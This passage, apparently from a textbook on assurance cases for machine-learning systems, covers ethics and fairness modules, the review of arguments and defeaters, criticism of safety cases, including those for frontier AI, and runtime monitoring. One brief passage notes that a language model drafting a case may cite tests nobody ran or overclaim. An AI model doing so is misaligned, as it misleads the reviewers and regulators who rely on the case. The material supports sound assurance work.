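The harm module covers privacy, bias and job losses as well as injury, so the conventional safety case supports only part of it. Evidence for both harms and benefits can include test results, measurements taken while the system is in use, and consultations with the people affected.

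In the justice module, authors combine the records from the benefit, harm and autonomy modules. They first remove unacceptable combinations, such as one group bearing risk without any benefit. They then check that the system doesn't entrench existing inequalities. Finally, representatives of the affected groups and a multidisciplinary team discuss what remains. They compare their intuitions with ethical principles and with technical, financial and legal facts, and adjust the plan until everyone can endorse it. This procedure, called reflective equilibrium, comes from the philosopher John Rawls.

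Porter and colleagues illustrate the pattern with an imagined robo-taxi service from a city's main railway station. Residents might agree to it on condition that the council publishes air quality data and re-evaluates the service if pollution exceeds an agreed threshold. Displaced taxi drivers might receive retraining. The example has no measurements. It also has a gap in its argument, because the top claim is about what people could reasonably reject, but the evidence is what a particular panel accepted. A panel dominated by the operator could accept something unreasonable. Porter and colleagues therefore want adequate representation of the most vulnerable groups and an independent participant, such as an ethicist.

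*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) puts the top claim in an ethics argument based on PRAISE, above the technical arguments. BIG stands for "balanced, integrated and grounded". One or more system safety arguments based on SACE support the ethics argument. Beneath each of these, AMLAS is used for models with a specific purpose. A separate module covers general-purpose models, such as large language models. For each capability of such a model, safety case authors argue either that it cannot cause unacceptable outcomes or that controls reduce the risk. They can support this with evaluations, independent audits and deliberate attempts to break the safeguards.

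BIG aims to let a reader trace a harm down to a detail of the model. One example is again a program that recommends vasopressor doses for sepsis. A sudden change of dose can cause dangerous swings in blood pressure. The program recommended large changes in 35% of cases, whereas clinicians had made them in 3%. Its developers changed its inputs, added a penalty for large changes to the loss function and retrained it, which cut the figure to 8%. A reader can easily trace the harm to the loss function. Whether 8% is acceptable, at nearly three times the clinicians' rate, has to be argued higher up in the assurance case.

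The examples in BIG come from separate projects, and none takes one system through every layer. Habli and colleagues themselves call for case studies. The layering can also leave unfairness unmeasured. Results about a model reach the ethics argument through a system argument that starts from hazards, so if nobody lists unequal protection as a hazard, the detector's developers have no requirement to measure it. Treating bias as a source of harm, as PRAISE does, reduces this risk.

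### Starting from a chosen goal or from users' requirements

The Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, has a method in which affected people help to design the argument, whereas Porter and colleagues fix most of their structure in advance. *Ethical Assurance* (Burr and Leslie, 2021) extended safety arguments to ethical, social and legal considerations and made public participation part of the process.

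The method, now called trustworthy and ethical assurance, has no fixed top claim. Authors choose a goal, such as fairness, break it into claims about properties of the project or system, and attach evidence to each claim. When the goal is fairness, the Alan Turing Institute calls the result a "fairness case". Guidance from Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), has a similar structure. One property in the ICO's *Annexe 5* concerns the target variable (the quantity a model learns to predict) and its measurable proxies. For instance, a hospital that used past spending as a proxy for medical need would underestimate the needs of patients who had struggled to get care.

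Suitable evidence includes records of decisions made throughout the project and results from software that measures statistical fairness. Burr and colleagues illustrate the method with two fairness cases in healthcare. One covers a program that predicts which patients with type 2 diabetes will develop high blood pressure, and the other covers software for analysing heart images. *Applying argument-based assurance to AI-based digital mental health technologies* describes how the Alan Turing Institute has also applied the method to mental health technologies. These applications suggest that the method is flexible, but an illustration of how to argue for fairness can't establish that patients receive fairer treatment.

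Zhou and Chen (2025), in *E-LENS*, start from users' requirements. Their top claim is that the AI model meets its defined ethical requirements. They derive these by adapting System Theoretic Process Analysis, a hazard analysis method. For a system that has to explain its decisions, the steps are:

1. Identify a loss: users can't get an understandable reason for an outcome.
2. Identify a hazard that could lead to it: the explanation is wrong.
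3. Find possible causes, such as an explanation method with the wrong parameters.
4. State a constraint: the system must not give a wrong explanation.
5. Turn the constraint into requirements that someone can check.

The last step is the weak point. For this constraint, Zhou and Chen require the system to display an explanation, display how faithful it is to the model's actual reasoning, test it on data that resemble real inputs, and document the method. None of these four requirements sets a minimum for faithfulness, so a system could meet them all while displaying a very poor score beside every explanation.

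Suppliers provide evidence by answering checklist questions and by running algorithms that measure properties such as fairness. An ethics validator comments on the answers until they are satisfactory, and a regulator can then send the case back. Zhou and Chen describe this process for a system that shortlists job applicants, but they report no measurements of bias in its decisions. Their worked example also doesn't weigh one principle against another, and separate checklists can't resolve conflicts between fairness and privacy. For example, a recruiter may need to know applicants' gender to test for bias, but collecting less personal data would better protect their privacy.

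### One case or several

PRAISE and BIG put all claims under one top claim, while the Turing method allows a separate case for each goal. Inter-module contracts could link those cases. The choice affects who can review the argument and where conflicts appear.

| Issue | One top claim with modules for safety, security and fairness | Separate cases linked by contracts |
|---|---|---|
| Review | Someone must judge how all the modules fit together | Specialists can review each case on its own |
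| Secrecy | Readers of the whole case may learn how to attack the system | The security case can stay restricted behind a short interface |
| Change | A change in any module may reopen the top claim | Each team revises its case on its own schedule and checks the contracts |
| Conflict | The top module can weigh one property against another | Every case may be sound although nobody has argued that the balance is acceptable |

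Security is the strongest reason for separation, because its evidence differs from evidence for safety. A measured miss rate depends on signs appearing as often as the operational profile predicts, but an attacker looks for the worst input, however rare it is in that profile. A detector that misses 1% of ordinary stop signs may miss every sign with a certain sticker, and finding one such sticker is enough for an attacker. The security team therefore has to argue from a threat analysis, which random road images can't replace.

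The safety case still relies on some of the security team's claims, for example that no outsider can alter the detector's software. The security team, in turn, has to know which functions could injure someone. A contract can handle both of these needs, but not a decision that improves one property and weakens another. Suppose a security fix has to reach every car within two days, but repeating the safety tests takes two weeks. Releasing the fix on time leaves the safety case with incomplete evidence, while waiting for the tests leaves the security case with a known weakness. Habli and colleagues argue that safety and security assurance need closer integration.

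A combination of the two designs would suit the vehicle best. Safety, security and fairness can have separate cases with specialist reviewers, and a small module above them can contain the top claim and the trade-offs. This keeps most of the independence that contracts provide and makes someone responsible for resolving each conflict.

### A threshold that leaves one group at greater risk

Suppose the vehicle becomes a robo-taxi, and its detector also has to find pedestrians. The team tries three confidence thresholds on 10,000 encounters, 9,500 with people on foot and 500 with people in wheelchairs. All figures in this example are invented.

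| Threshold | Missed on foot | Missed in wheelchairs | Missed overall | False stops per 1,000 miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 380 (4%) | 50 (10%) | 4.3% | 1 |
| 0.4 | 190 (2%) | 45 (9%) | 2.35% | 3 |
| 0.2 | 152 (1.6%) | 20 (4%) | 1.72% | 12 |

The safety requirements allow the detector to miss at most 3% of pedestrians overall and to cause at most five false stops per 1,000 miles. Only the threshold of 0.4 meets both requirements. Compared with 0.6, it prevents 195 misses, but only five of those involve wheelchair users. Wheelchair users were 2.5 times as likely as people on foot to be missed at 0.6, and are 4.5 times as likely at 0.4.

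If the fairness claim required the smallest possible ratio between the groups' miss rates, the team would have to prefer a threshold of 0.6 to one of 0.4, although both groups are worse off at 0.6. A limit on each group's miss rate avoids this, and both thresholds fail if the limit is 5%. At 0.2, the observed rate for wheelchair users is low enough, but the false stops endanger passengers and the drivers behind them. The evidence is also too weak to establish that 0.2 meets the limit, because 20 misses in 500 independent encounters show with 95% confidence only that the true rate is below about 5.8%.

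No threshold satisfies every requirement, so somebody has to change the design or accept a shortfall. The detector's module should report a miss rate for each group. The safety module can then record that a threshold of 0.4 meets its limits, and the fairness module can record that the same threshold doesn't meet the limit for wheelchair users. The trade-off belongs in the module above them, which in PRAISE is the justice module.

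If the taxis can't carry wheelchairs, wheelchair users may bear the highest risk and get no benefit. Porter and colleagues would not accept deployment until this changed. The operator could buy accessible taxis, and the engineers could add a second sensor or reduce the taxis' speed in crowded streets while the developers collect more images of wheelchair users. The affected groups, including wheelchair users, or their trusted representatives must agree to any remaining risk. Habli and colleagues suggest that regulators can act as representatives. The developers and the operator take part in the discussion, but they can't accept a risk on behalf of wheelchair users, and no agreement releases them from their legal duties.

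The record should contain the options the group considered, the counts and sample sizes, the names of those who agreed, and the conditions for reopening the decision. The threshold should also appear as context in the detector's interface. Otherwise a developer who later raises it to 0.5 to prevent false stops could undo the agreement without knowing it exists.

The testers saw the conflict only because they counted wheelchair users separately. Habli and colleagues warn that legal lists of protected characteristics are often too coarse to reveal smaller groups, such as people who belong to two minorities at once. They describe a method that scores each image by how closely it resembles the rest of the data. Unusual images are more likely to produce errors, so developers look for features they share and then collect more examples.

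### Whether evidence can support such claims

Critics object that claims that use words like "fair" are too vague for any evidence to support. Porter and colleagues discuss a version of this objection from Munn, who calls ethical principles meaningless because they leave contested terms undefined and conflicts unresolved, isolated because engineers ignore them, and toothless because nobody enforces them.

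A case can replace an untestable claim such as "the detector is fair" with one that is as testable as any safety requirement, such as "the detector misses at most 5% of pedestrians in each listed group". Lee and colleagues argue that explicit claims, evidence and comparisons with a baseline make ethical concerns easier to assess consistently. Habli and colleagues give the example of a robot that helps people dress at home. Its designers turn principles such as privacy and autonomy into rules, written in a language precise enough for software tools. A rule to close the curtains before undressing someone could conflict with that person's wish to keep them open, and the designers would have to decide which takes priority.

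This answers the objection for claims about things someone can count or check. It doesn't justify the 5%, but people also had to choose how many missed stop signs to allow in an "acceptably safe" system. The objection is stronger against claims about dignity, psychological harm or undue influence. Porter and colleagues acknowledge that they have no settled way to measure these. They propose recording the uncertainty and taking it into account in the discussion, which is honest but leaves a reviewer with little to test. People writing an assurance case can at least keep such claims in separate modules, so that a precise miss rate doesn't make them seem better supported than they are.

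## Reviewing the case and finding its faults

The people who write an assurance case usually need its top claim to be true, because they can't sell or operate the system otherwise. So somebody else has to look for reasons why it might be false. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) recommends doing this in stages. The reviewer first works out what the argument is, then checks its structure, then checks whether it includes enough explanation for a reader to follow. The reviewer attacks the argument and audits the evidence only after these checks. If the case fails an early stage, there may be little point in continuing, since an argument can look weak just because it is unclear.

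Reviews can begin long before the case is complete. An approval body will rarely accept an interim conclusion, but it can say whether it sees a serious flaw in the proposed approach. Colleagues who did not help write the case can also play the role of the approval body.

### The review procedure

The following steps adapt the staged review to a case made of modules.

1. Read the top claim and its context. Words such as "effective" and "timely" mean little until the context defines them. A context can also be so narrow that the claim is useless, as with a system that is safe only on Tuesdays.
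2. Check each inference by asking whether the lower claims could all be true while the upper one is false. A car travelling at 80 miles per hour seems to be breaking the speed limit, unless it is on a private road.
3. Open every item of evidence and confirm that it supports the claim directly above it. Note which version of the model it describes, who produced it, whether anyone reviewed it and how many mistakes it contains.
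4. Look for missing hazards. The diagram won't reveal them, so this step needs accident reports and people who know the roads.
5. Trace every away goal to the module it names, and from there down to evidence.
6. List the assumptions of all the modules side by side and compare them.
7. Seek defeaters, which are specific reasons to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or a step of the argument, and record how the authors answered each one.

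For step 2, the SCSC Assurance Case Working Group lists six qualities of a sufficient argument. The examples apply them to the stop-sign detector.

| Quality | Question | Example of a weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Do the lower claims cover the whole of the upper one? | Tests include rain and fog but no glare |
| Dependency | Do separate lines of support share a weakness? | The simulator tests and the robustness proof use the same model of fog |
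| Definition | Is the context too wide or too narrow? | The claim holds only on the test route |
| Directness | Does the evidence concern the product or only the way people made it? | Labellers' training records are the only evidence that the detector finds signs |
| Relevance | Does the evidence concern this version? | The report describes the model before retraining |
| Robustness | How little would have to change for the claim to fail? | A score of 95.1% against a limit of 95% |

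A narrow pass in a deliberately pessimistic analysis may be more persuasive than a comfortable pass in an optimistic one. Reviewers should name the quality that is lacking, since authors can act on "the tests do not cover glare" but not on "insufficient argument".

### Assurance claim points

The solid arrow from a claim to a test report gives no reason to believe the report is sufficient. Version 3 of GSN lets authors attach an assurance claim point, a small solid square, to such a link. The square's label refers to a separate argument about how much confidence the link deserves, which keeps the main argument short.

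The position of the square determines what the separate argument has to cover. If the square is on the line between a test report and a claim about the detector, the argument addresses whether those tests are appropriate and sufficient for that claim. If the square is on the report itself, the argument addresses whether the report is trustworthy. When several reports support one claim together, a single square covers all the links.

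The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's guidance divides a confidence argument into reasons to believe the assertion, gaps in the authors' knowledge, and an explanation of why the remaining gaps are tolerable. In one example, the safety case for an imaginary insulin pump relies on a design document, which would no longer describe the pump if a patient had modified it. The example gives two reasons to tolerate this gap: nobody has reported such tampering, and the pump's own checks would probably detect it. The first reason is weak, because patients who tamper with a pump may not report it. The second explains why tampering would do limited damage to the argument.

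Reviewers can also use known gaps to decide where to look for failures. If no test of the stop-sign detector includes low sun, they can start there. The team can close the gap by changing the design, restricting the vehicle's use, adding an independent line of argument or collecting more evidence. It can't close every gap, and every document in a confidence argument may itself need a confidence argument, so authors should probably reserve the squares for the links that matter most to the top claim.

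### Recording challenges and answers

Bloomfield and colleagues distinguish rebutting defeaters, which are reasons to believe the opposite of a claim, from undercutting defeaters, which are reasons to doubt it. Some researchers add undermining defeaters, which concern the trustworthiness of evidence. Suppose the claim is that the detector finds at least 95% of signs in heavy rain, and the evidence comes from a simulator.

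| Defeater | Example |
|---|---|
| Rebutting | In road tests in heavy rain, the detector found only 80% of signs |
| Undercutting | The simulated rain never leaves drops on the lens |
| Undermining | Somebody edited the simulator's log after the test |

The GSN standard uses "rebuttal" and "undercutting" inconsistently, as the SCSC Assurance Case Working Group acknowledges. In the standard's section on reviews, a rebuttal supports a contrary conclusion and undercutting attacks the reasoning. In its section on challenges, a rebuttal is a supported counter-argument, while undercutting means citing an item of evidence. A report of the road tests would be a rebuttal under the first definition and could be undercutting under the second. Teams should agree on definitions before they start a log of defeaters.

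In GSN, a challenge is a goal or a solution with a dashed arrow to whatever it disputes. A cross marks anything the challenge defeats. Authors can also challenge the challenge, and if they succeed, the original element becomes valid again.

A challenge arrow must point at the part of the argument that is faulty. For example, if a sound report on dry-road tests is used to support a claim about all weather, the challenge belongs on the link between them, because crossing out the report would also remove support from any claim about dry roads that cites it. If several lower claims together support the upper one, GSN doesn't allow a challenge to just one of the links, so the author inserts a strategy that describes the whole step and challenges the strategy.

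When a fault is found, someone must judge how much it affects the rest of the case. A claim with three separate lines of support may still hold if one fails, although the argument is weaker. The reasons for this judgement belong in the text that accompanies the diagram.

An answer to a challenge needs as much scrutiny as the original claim. In one example by the SCSC Assurance Case Working Group, the claim is that a team has identified all threats through a structured brainstorm. One challenge is that brainstorming is a poor method, and the answer is that standards recommend it. That answer supports the choice of method but doesn't establish that the team found every threat. Another challenge is that a particular threat is missing from the register, and the answer is that this threat is unrealistic in the system's surroundings. Even if that is true, the original claim is still false and should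 be changed to "all realistic threats".

Reviewers could keep raising doubts forever, since almost any inductive step has some conceivable exception. One way to set an end point is to apply a fixed list of guidewords to every element of the argument, although the review may then miss faults that the list doesn't cover.

### Adelard's defeater pattern and Assurance 2.0

The 2021 report by Bloomfield and colleagues contains a reusable pattern for defeaters. One branch supports a claim. For example, a statistical test might give 95% confidence that the detector finds 95% of signs. The other branch lists doubts that the test does not address, such as wrong labels, poor coverage or the testers' bias. The case author evaluates the two branches together and states a revised confidence in the claim. A "side claim" has to justify how the case author combined them.

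Each doubt can lead to a new claim, new evidence, or a decision that the doubt doesn't apply. Bloomfield and colleagues regard numerical methods for combining doubts as a research topic. In many cases, authors work on the doubts until they judge that no significant ones remain. The confidence then stays at the level the test set, so the result depends on how honestly they judged each doubt.

The report includes lists of defeaters for requirements, hazard analysis, safety monitors, ML sensors and later changes. Specialists from the Ministry of Defence and experts from the United States and Germany joined workshops in June and July 2020 to help identify these defeaters. Bloomfield and colleagues report a good reception but had not yet applied the templates to a specific vehicle, so the workshops don't show how many faults reviewers would find by using the lists on a real case.

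In a related pattern for evidence, a report that "purports to demonstrate" a claim is sufficient only if the case also claims that the report is trustworthy. If the same test team produced half of the reports in a case, one argument about the team's competence and record-keeping can cover all of those reports.

These patterns belong to Assurance 2.0, an approach that Robin Bloomfield and the computer scientist John Rushby developed to make cases more rigorous. Its arguments are built from five kinds of step: splitting a claim into parts, making it more precise, transferring it to an equivalent object, calculating or proving it, and attaching evidence. A side claim justifies each step. For example, transferring a result from a test computer to the vehicle's computer requires a side claim that the two produce the same labels. Bloomfield and colleagues often leave side claims out of their templates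 to save space but expect a real case to contain them, so a reviewer can look for steps that lack one and ask the authors to add it.

### Common faults and their signs

| Fault | Sign | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Circular support between modules | Tracing a claim to its support leads back to the same claim | Follow individual claims as well as links between modules |
| Context that differs across an interface | The same words appear with different issue numbers, units or frequencies | Put the two definitions side by side |
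| Test data that leaked into training | The score falls sharply at junctions the developers never filmed | Compare the data sets by place and journey, not by file name |
| An average that hides a bad condition | One score covers the whole ODD | Ask for hits and misses in each condition |
| A claim that no evidence could refute | The authors can't name a result that would make them withdraw it | Replace words such as "appropriate" with a limit |
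| Evidence in the place of context | A test report or fault tree sits beside the claim instead of beneath it | Move it and check whether it supports the claim |
| A claim inside a strategy | The strategy describes the system, for example "two cameras used" | Write it as a goal and ask for support |

The last two faults come from the SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's list of common errors in GSN diagrams. These apparently stylistic faults can keep a claim from being reviewed, because readers don't expect to find supporting evidence in a context box or an unsupported claim in a strategy.

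### A flawed argument about the stop-sign detector

The following invented argument contains three of these faults. It has two modules, written by different teams.

Detector module:

- **D1 (top claim):** In every weather condition in the ODD, the detector finds the stop sign in at least 95% of frames within 80 metres. *Context:* the ODD includes thick fog.
- **D2:** The detector found the sign in 9,620 of 10,000 verification frames, or 96.2%. *Evidence:* test report.
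- **D3:** The developers did not train the detector on the verification data. *Evidence:* a comparison of files that found no image in both sets.
- **D4 (away goal):** Every frame from the camera is good enough for the detector. *Support:* C1 in the camera module.

Camera module:

- **C1 (top claim):** Every frame from the camera is good enough for the detector.
- **C2 (away goal):** In every weather condition in the ODD, the detector finds the stop sign in at least 95% of frames within 80 metres. *Support:* D1 in the detector module.

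The support for D1 is circular. D1 depends on D4, which repeats C1, and C1's only support is C2, which repeats D1. Neither team can see the loop in its own diagram. The camera team can break the loop by defining "good enough" as limits on brightness, noise and resolution, and testing the camera against those limits.

The average detection rate hides poor performance in thick fog. The test report's appendix divides the frames by weather. The detector found the sign in 9,555 of 9,800 clear frames (97.5%), but in only 65 of 200 frames with thick fog (32.5%). This rebuts D1, since D1 covers every weather condition. The team has to improve the detector, add another sensor or take thick fog out of the ODD.

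The 10,000 verification frames are a random sixth of 60,000 video frames, and the developers received the rest. Most frames have a neighbour on each side, a thirtieth of a second away. The chance that both neighbours are also in the verification set is about 1 in 36, so about 97% of the verification frames have a near-copy in the developers' data. The file comparison in D3 is accurate but does not detect this leak, because no two files are identical.

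The reviewers could record these findings in a log.

| Doubt | What it attacks | Answer | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1 and D1 support each other | The support for both claims | Test the camera against numerical limits | Closed if the camera passes |
| The detector finds only 32.5% of signs in thick fog | D1 | Take thick fog out of the ODD | D1 becomes narrower, and the vehicle needs a way to recognise thick fog |
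| Verification frames have near-copies in the developers' data | The step from D2 and D3 to D1 | Film new approaches at other junctions and repeat the test | Open until the results arrive |

Removing thick fog from the ODD raises the score to 97.5%, but that figure also comes from frames with near-copies. The team therefore can't accept D1 after closing just one item in the log.

### The case against assurance cases

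Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argues that assurance cases encourage confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and remember information that supports an existing belief. An author who starts from "the vehicle is safe" will look for evidence that it is. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group reports that Leveson wants certification to focus on trying to show that a system is unsafe.

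Related biases can affect an honest team too. Engineers may check the labels carefully only when the detector fails a test, so they correct only the labelling mistakes that lower its score. An author who has spent years on a case may also dismiss a growing number of failures in service because they contradict the earlier analysis.

The best-known example is the safety case for the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. In September 2006 a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official *Nimrod Review* (2009) found that the people who prepared its safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, so the work became a paperwork exercise. Haddon-Cave warned that the top goal of a GSN diagram can assume the conclusion and turn the case into a self-fulfilling prophecy. He also criticised consultants for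 producing enormous charts that became an end in themselves.

Defenders accept much of this criticism but argue that authors can correct the bias. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group traces part of the problem to common definitions, under which a safety case must be a compelling argument that a system is safe. It proposes defining a safety case instead as an unbiased account of a system's safe and unsafe characteristics. On this view, a case that shows a vehicle isn't yet safe has succeeded, because it gives decision-makers important information. The group also warns that looking only for danger would replace a positive bias with a negative one. Its advice includes asking colleagues "Why am I wrong?" instead of "Am I right?" and, possibly, writing a separate "unsafe case", much as a court hears both sides.

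GSN's notation for challenges is another response. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Standard Changes from Version 2 to Version 3* (2021) refers to Haddon-Cave's criticism of bias when introducing it. Ibrahim Habli and Tim Kelly warned in 2007, before the review, that a GSN diagram only depicts a safety case and shouldn't be mistaken for one.

These replies show that a case can include the evidence against it, but they don't give a company whose sales depend on approval a reason to look for that evidence. A courtroom has a separate prosecutor, whereas the same company often pays for both the safety case and its review. Better definitions and symbols will probably help most where reviewers are independent and can delay a release.

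### Criticism of safety cases for frontier AI

The same dispute has arisen over frontier AI, meaning general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced current ones. Several developers and the UK's AI Security Institute have adopted the idea of safety cases for such models. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) says that this work uses the term but omits much of the method.

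Feakins and colleagues' main objection is that many of the proposed cases begin only once a model exists, when they argue that tests have found no dangerous abilities. Engineers in other industries build the argument from the start of development and continue it until they retire the system. Feakins and colleagues give the example of aircraft, which are safe because of engineering decisions throughout development, not merely because they don't crash in tests. For a language model, such decisions might include changing the training data or using methods that limit the model's knowledge of biological weapons.

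The comparison with aircraft has limits, because developers discover many of a model's abilities only after training. An assurance case for a model may therefore have to rely more on tests of the finished product than one for an aircraft does. But this reliance also makes it more important to record decisions during training, since tests can miss an ability nobody thought to look for.

Feakins and colleagues also criticise the structure of particular arguments, including one that places evidence directly beneath the claim that an AI system poses no risk of novel cyberattack, without any reasoning between them. GSN allows this, so the missing step would matter less if the claim were "the model failed all 50 test attacks". But a claim of no risk goes much further than any set of test results, so readers need to see the reasoning that connects the two.

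They also object to a separate safety case for pretraining, the first stage of training a model, because decisions at different stages affect one another. A similar objection could apply to any modular case. Kelly's answer is to publish what each module needs from the others. The criticism would be fair for a pretraining case without such an interface, but dividing the work isn't itself a mistake.

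The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt argues that safety cases have bad "epistemic effects" and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case is meant for collecting evidence about risk throughout development. They fear that current practice could become "paper safety", a bureaucratic exercise that confirms a decision already made. Their reply describes how companies should use safety cases but leaves open whether companies under commercial pressure would do so. They also note that the Ministry of Defence reviewed and rejected an alternative called the "risk case".

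### How well reviews find faults

Research on whether assurance cases improve decisions consists mostly of surveys and practitioners' experience. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group describes a year-long NASA study that surveyed more than 50 sources and interviewed nearly a dozen practitioners. The study grouped its results under seven claimed benefits, with evidence for and against each. In another study, practitioners built cases for seven systems in the car, rail and industrial control sectors using eliminative argumentation, a method of raising and removing doubts. They suggest that the method increased confidence in the cases. Greater confidence is an improvement only if it is justified. Neither summary mentions a comparison with teams that worked without an assurance case.

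The working group also cites a study of two accidents involving new technology, in which systematic challenges might have exposed weaknesses such as single points of failure and poor operating procedures. This is encouraging but easy to overrate, because the researchers knew both systems had failed, while reviewers in practice don't know which of many doubts will matter. The group calls the use of such challenges relatively immature and short of public examples.

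A team can measure how well its reviewers find faults by planting some in a copy of the case. Suppose it plants 20 and the reviewers find 14 of them, or 70%. If they also find 21 faults that nobody planted, and these were equally easy to find, the case probably contained about 21/0.7 = 30 such faults, of which 9 are still unfound. The true number is likely to be higher, because people tend to plant the kinds of fault they already know.

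The same test is useful before a team relies on a language model as a reviewer. Suppose a case has 400 elements, 20 of which contain planted faults. If the model flags 15 of the faulty elements and 38 of the 380 sound ones, it misses 25% of the faults and has a false alarm rate of 10%. Only 28% of its 53 flags point to a real fault. People can check 53 elements much faster than 400, but they will miss five faults if they treat the other 347 as sound. The planted faults should be in an unpublished case, because textbook examples and their corrections may have been in the model's training data.

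Language models can also draft arguments by filling in patterns. A draft may read well but cite a test nobody ran, or claim more than the cited report supports. Opening every item of evidence, as in step 3 of the review, should expose both faults. If the same model drafts and reviews the case, it may miss its own mistakes, much as two detectors trained on the same images can miss the same signs. It is safer to have the model propose defeaters for people to investigate, because a poor suggestion takes some time to check but doesn't remove a doubt from the log.

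## Keeping the case valid in operation and after updates

A review can only judge an assurance case as it stands on the day. The stop-sign vehicle may then drive for ten years, and an argument that was sound at release can become false without anyone editing it. This can happen in several ways:

- **The inputs drift.** Camera lenses become scratched, and the frames look less and less like the training images.
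- **The surroundings or the users change.** Trees grow in front of signs, or the operator starts a night service.
- **A new hazard appears.** A delivery company paints a stop sign on the back of its vans.
- **The developers retrain the model.** The old test results no longer apply.

The Royal College of Radiologists similarly warns that the performance of AI tools can change because of software updates, shifts in the patient population, and differences in imaging equipment and protocols.

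Operators' decisions can also gradually make a case invalid. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (Denney and Pai, 2024) distinguishes changes in the surroundings from "practical drift", in which operators gradually relax safeguards to improve the service. Suppose the vehicle's operator cleans the cameras every three days instead of daily, to keep more cars on the road. No crashes follow, so the operator extends the interval to a week. Each step seems harmless, but the risk rises above the level the regulator approved. The lack of accidents is weak evidence that the risk is still acceptable, because accidents are rare even when the risk is too high.

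### Turning assumptions into indicators

The deployment assumptions log lists what must remain true, but someone has to check that each entry still holds. Denney and Pai define a safety indicator as a metric, a threshold and an exposure, which is the period or number of events over which the metric is counted. For example, "at most ten missed signs in 50,000 approaches" has all three. An indicator also needs an owner who monitors it and a response agreed in advance, because otherwise a breach may not lead to any action.

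*Transfer Assurance for Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems* (Picardi, Hawkins and colleagues, 2023) describes how to derive monitors from the safety case. Engineers review the case's evidence, assumptions, context and justifications to identify which changes would invalidate the argument. For example, if developers trained a speech recogniser on adult voices, the system needs a way to detect a child's voice.

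In another of their examples, a classifier is 87% accurate on a class of object that the system encounters once every ten hours, so it makes an error about every 77 hours. If the system starts to encounter such objects every hour, errors occur about every 8 hours, even though the classifier's accuracy hasn't changed. Picardi and colleagues suggest detecting the change by counting the classifier's own predictions. The count will be too low if the classifier often misses the object, so a separate source of data would be better.

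Monitoring a learned component is difficult because the vehicle usually doesn't know the right answer. Picardi and colleagues propose several substitutes:

- Compare sensors that normally agree.
- Check that objects obey physical laws, since a pedestrian can't vanish between two frames.
- Use the vehicle's location to recognise implausible results, such as a 30 mph sign on a British motorway.
- Count events that tend to precede accidents, such as emergency stops.

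The following table applies these ideas to the stop-sign detector. The thresholds are illustrative.

| Assumption | Metric | Threshold and exposure | Owner | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thick fog occurs at no more than 2% of signs | Share of approaches to mapped stop signs with visibility below 80 metres | Over 2% in twelve months, or over 6% in any month | Operator | Reduce speed or suspend trips in fog, and recalculate the overall miss rate |
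| The vehicle misses at most one stop sign in 5,000 | Mapped signs that the vehicle has not confirmed by the point where gentle braking must begin | 16 or more in 50,000 approaches | Detector team | Study the recordings, and restrict the routes or return to the previous model |
| False stop signs appear in fewer than 1% of frames | Frames in which the detector reports a stop sign on a motorway's main carriageway | Over 1% in 100 hours, or any braking that results | Decision software team | Check the reports against the map and find the objects responsible |

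The fog indicator needs a definition of thick fog that a sensor can measure. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) divides fog into five bands by visibility, with the thickest below 60 metres. The stop-sign team needs a boundary of at least 80 metres, because SR1 covers signs up to that distance. The indicator also needs data from a long period of operation, because one foggy morning can affect thousands of approaches and a large count may represent only a few spells of fog.

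A fleet of 100 cars makes 50,000 sign approaches in about a week if each car drives 1,000 miles and meets 500 signs. A fleet exactly at the limit would miss ten signs on average, and would miss 16 or more only about 5% of the time, so a count of 16 is strong evidence of a problem. A count of 12 doesn't show that the miss rate is acceptable, because the team would need four misses or fewer to conclude with 95% confidence that the rate is below the limit. If the count is from 5 to 15, the team should keep counting. The missed-sign indicator covers only signs on the map, so it can't detect when cars miss temporary signs.

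The limit on frames with false signs is weak by itself because it allows an hour of them in 100 hours, so the table also counts any braking. Even with both measures, the detector may do worse in towns, which have more shop fronts and advertising boards than motorways.

### Online and offline monitoring

Paterson and colleagues use "online monitoring" to mean continuously checking whether the component meets its safety requirements during use. If it doesn't, the vehicle has to respond at once, for example by switching to another component or a more cautious mode. Offline monitoring checks whether the requirements are still right, because changes in the organisation or the surroundings can make them unsuitable even if the component meets them all.

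Suppose the manufacturer introduces a heavier version of the car, for which gentle braking means 2.7 m/s² instead of 3. From 20 metres per second, the stopping distance grows from 77 to 84 metres. A detector that reports every sign at exactly 80 metres still satisfies SR1, and the online monitor shows no fault, but the car can no longer stop gently in time. Someone has to notice that the change to the vehicle has undermined a requirement on the detector, because no sensor in the car will reveal it. Offline monitoring therefore depends largely on people who read incident reports, follow changes in the law and talk to the system's users.

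### A prostate-cancer program in hospital use

Paterson and colleagues illustrate offline monitoring with a program that helps pathologists diagnose prostate cancer. Jia, Verrill and colleagues studied this program, the Paige Prostate Suite, at one of three National Health Service trusts that were trying it out, in *A deployment safety case for AI-assisted prostate cancer diagnosis* (2025). One part of the program classifies an image of a biopsy slide as suspicious or not. If the image is suspicious, it marks the most suspicious point and produces a tissue map that fogs out the areas it classifies as benign. Another part estimates the Gleason score, a measure of how aggressive the cancer is. The pathologist makes the final diagnosis.

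A team with clinical, ML and safety expertise mapped how slides and results move through the hospital. For each flow of information, the team asked what would happen if it failed, for example by being missing, late or incorrect. The team identified eight clinical hazards, one of which was that the program correctly flags a slide as cancerous but obscures part of the tumour in its tissue map.

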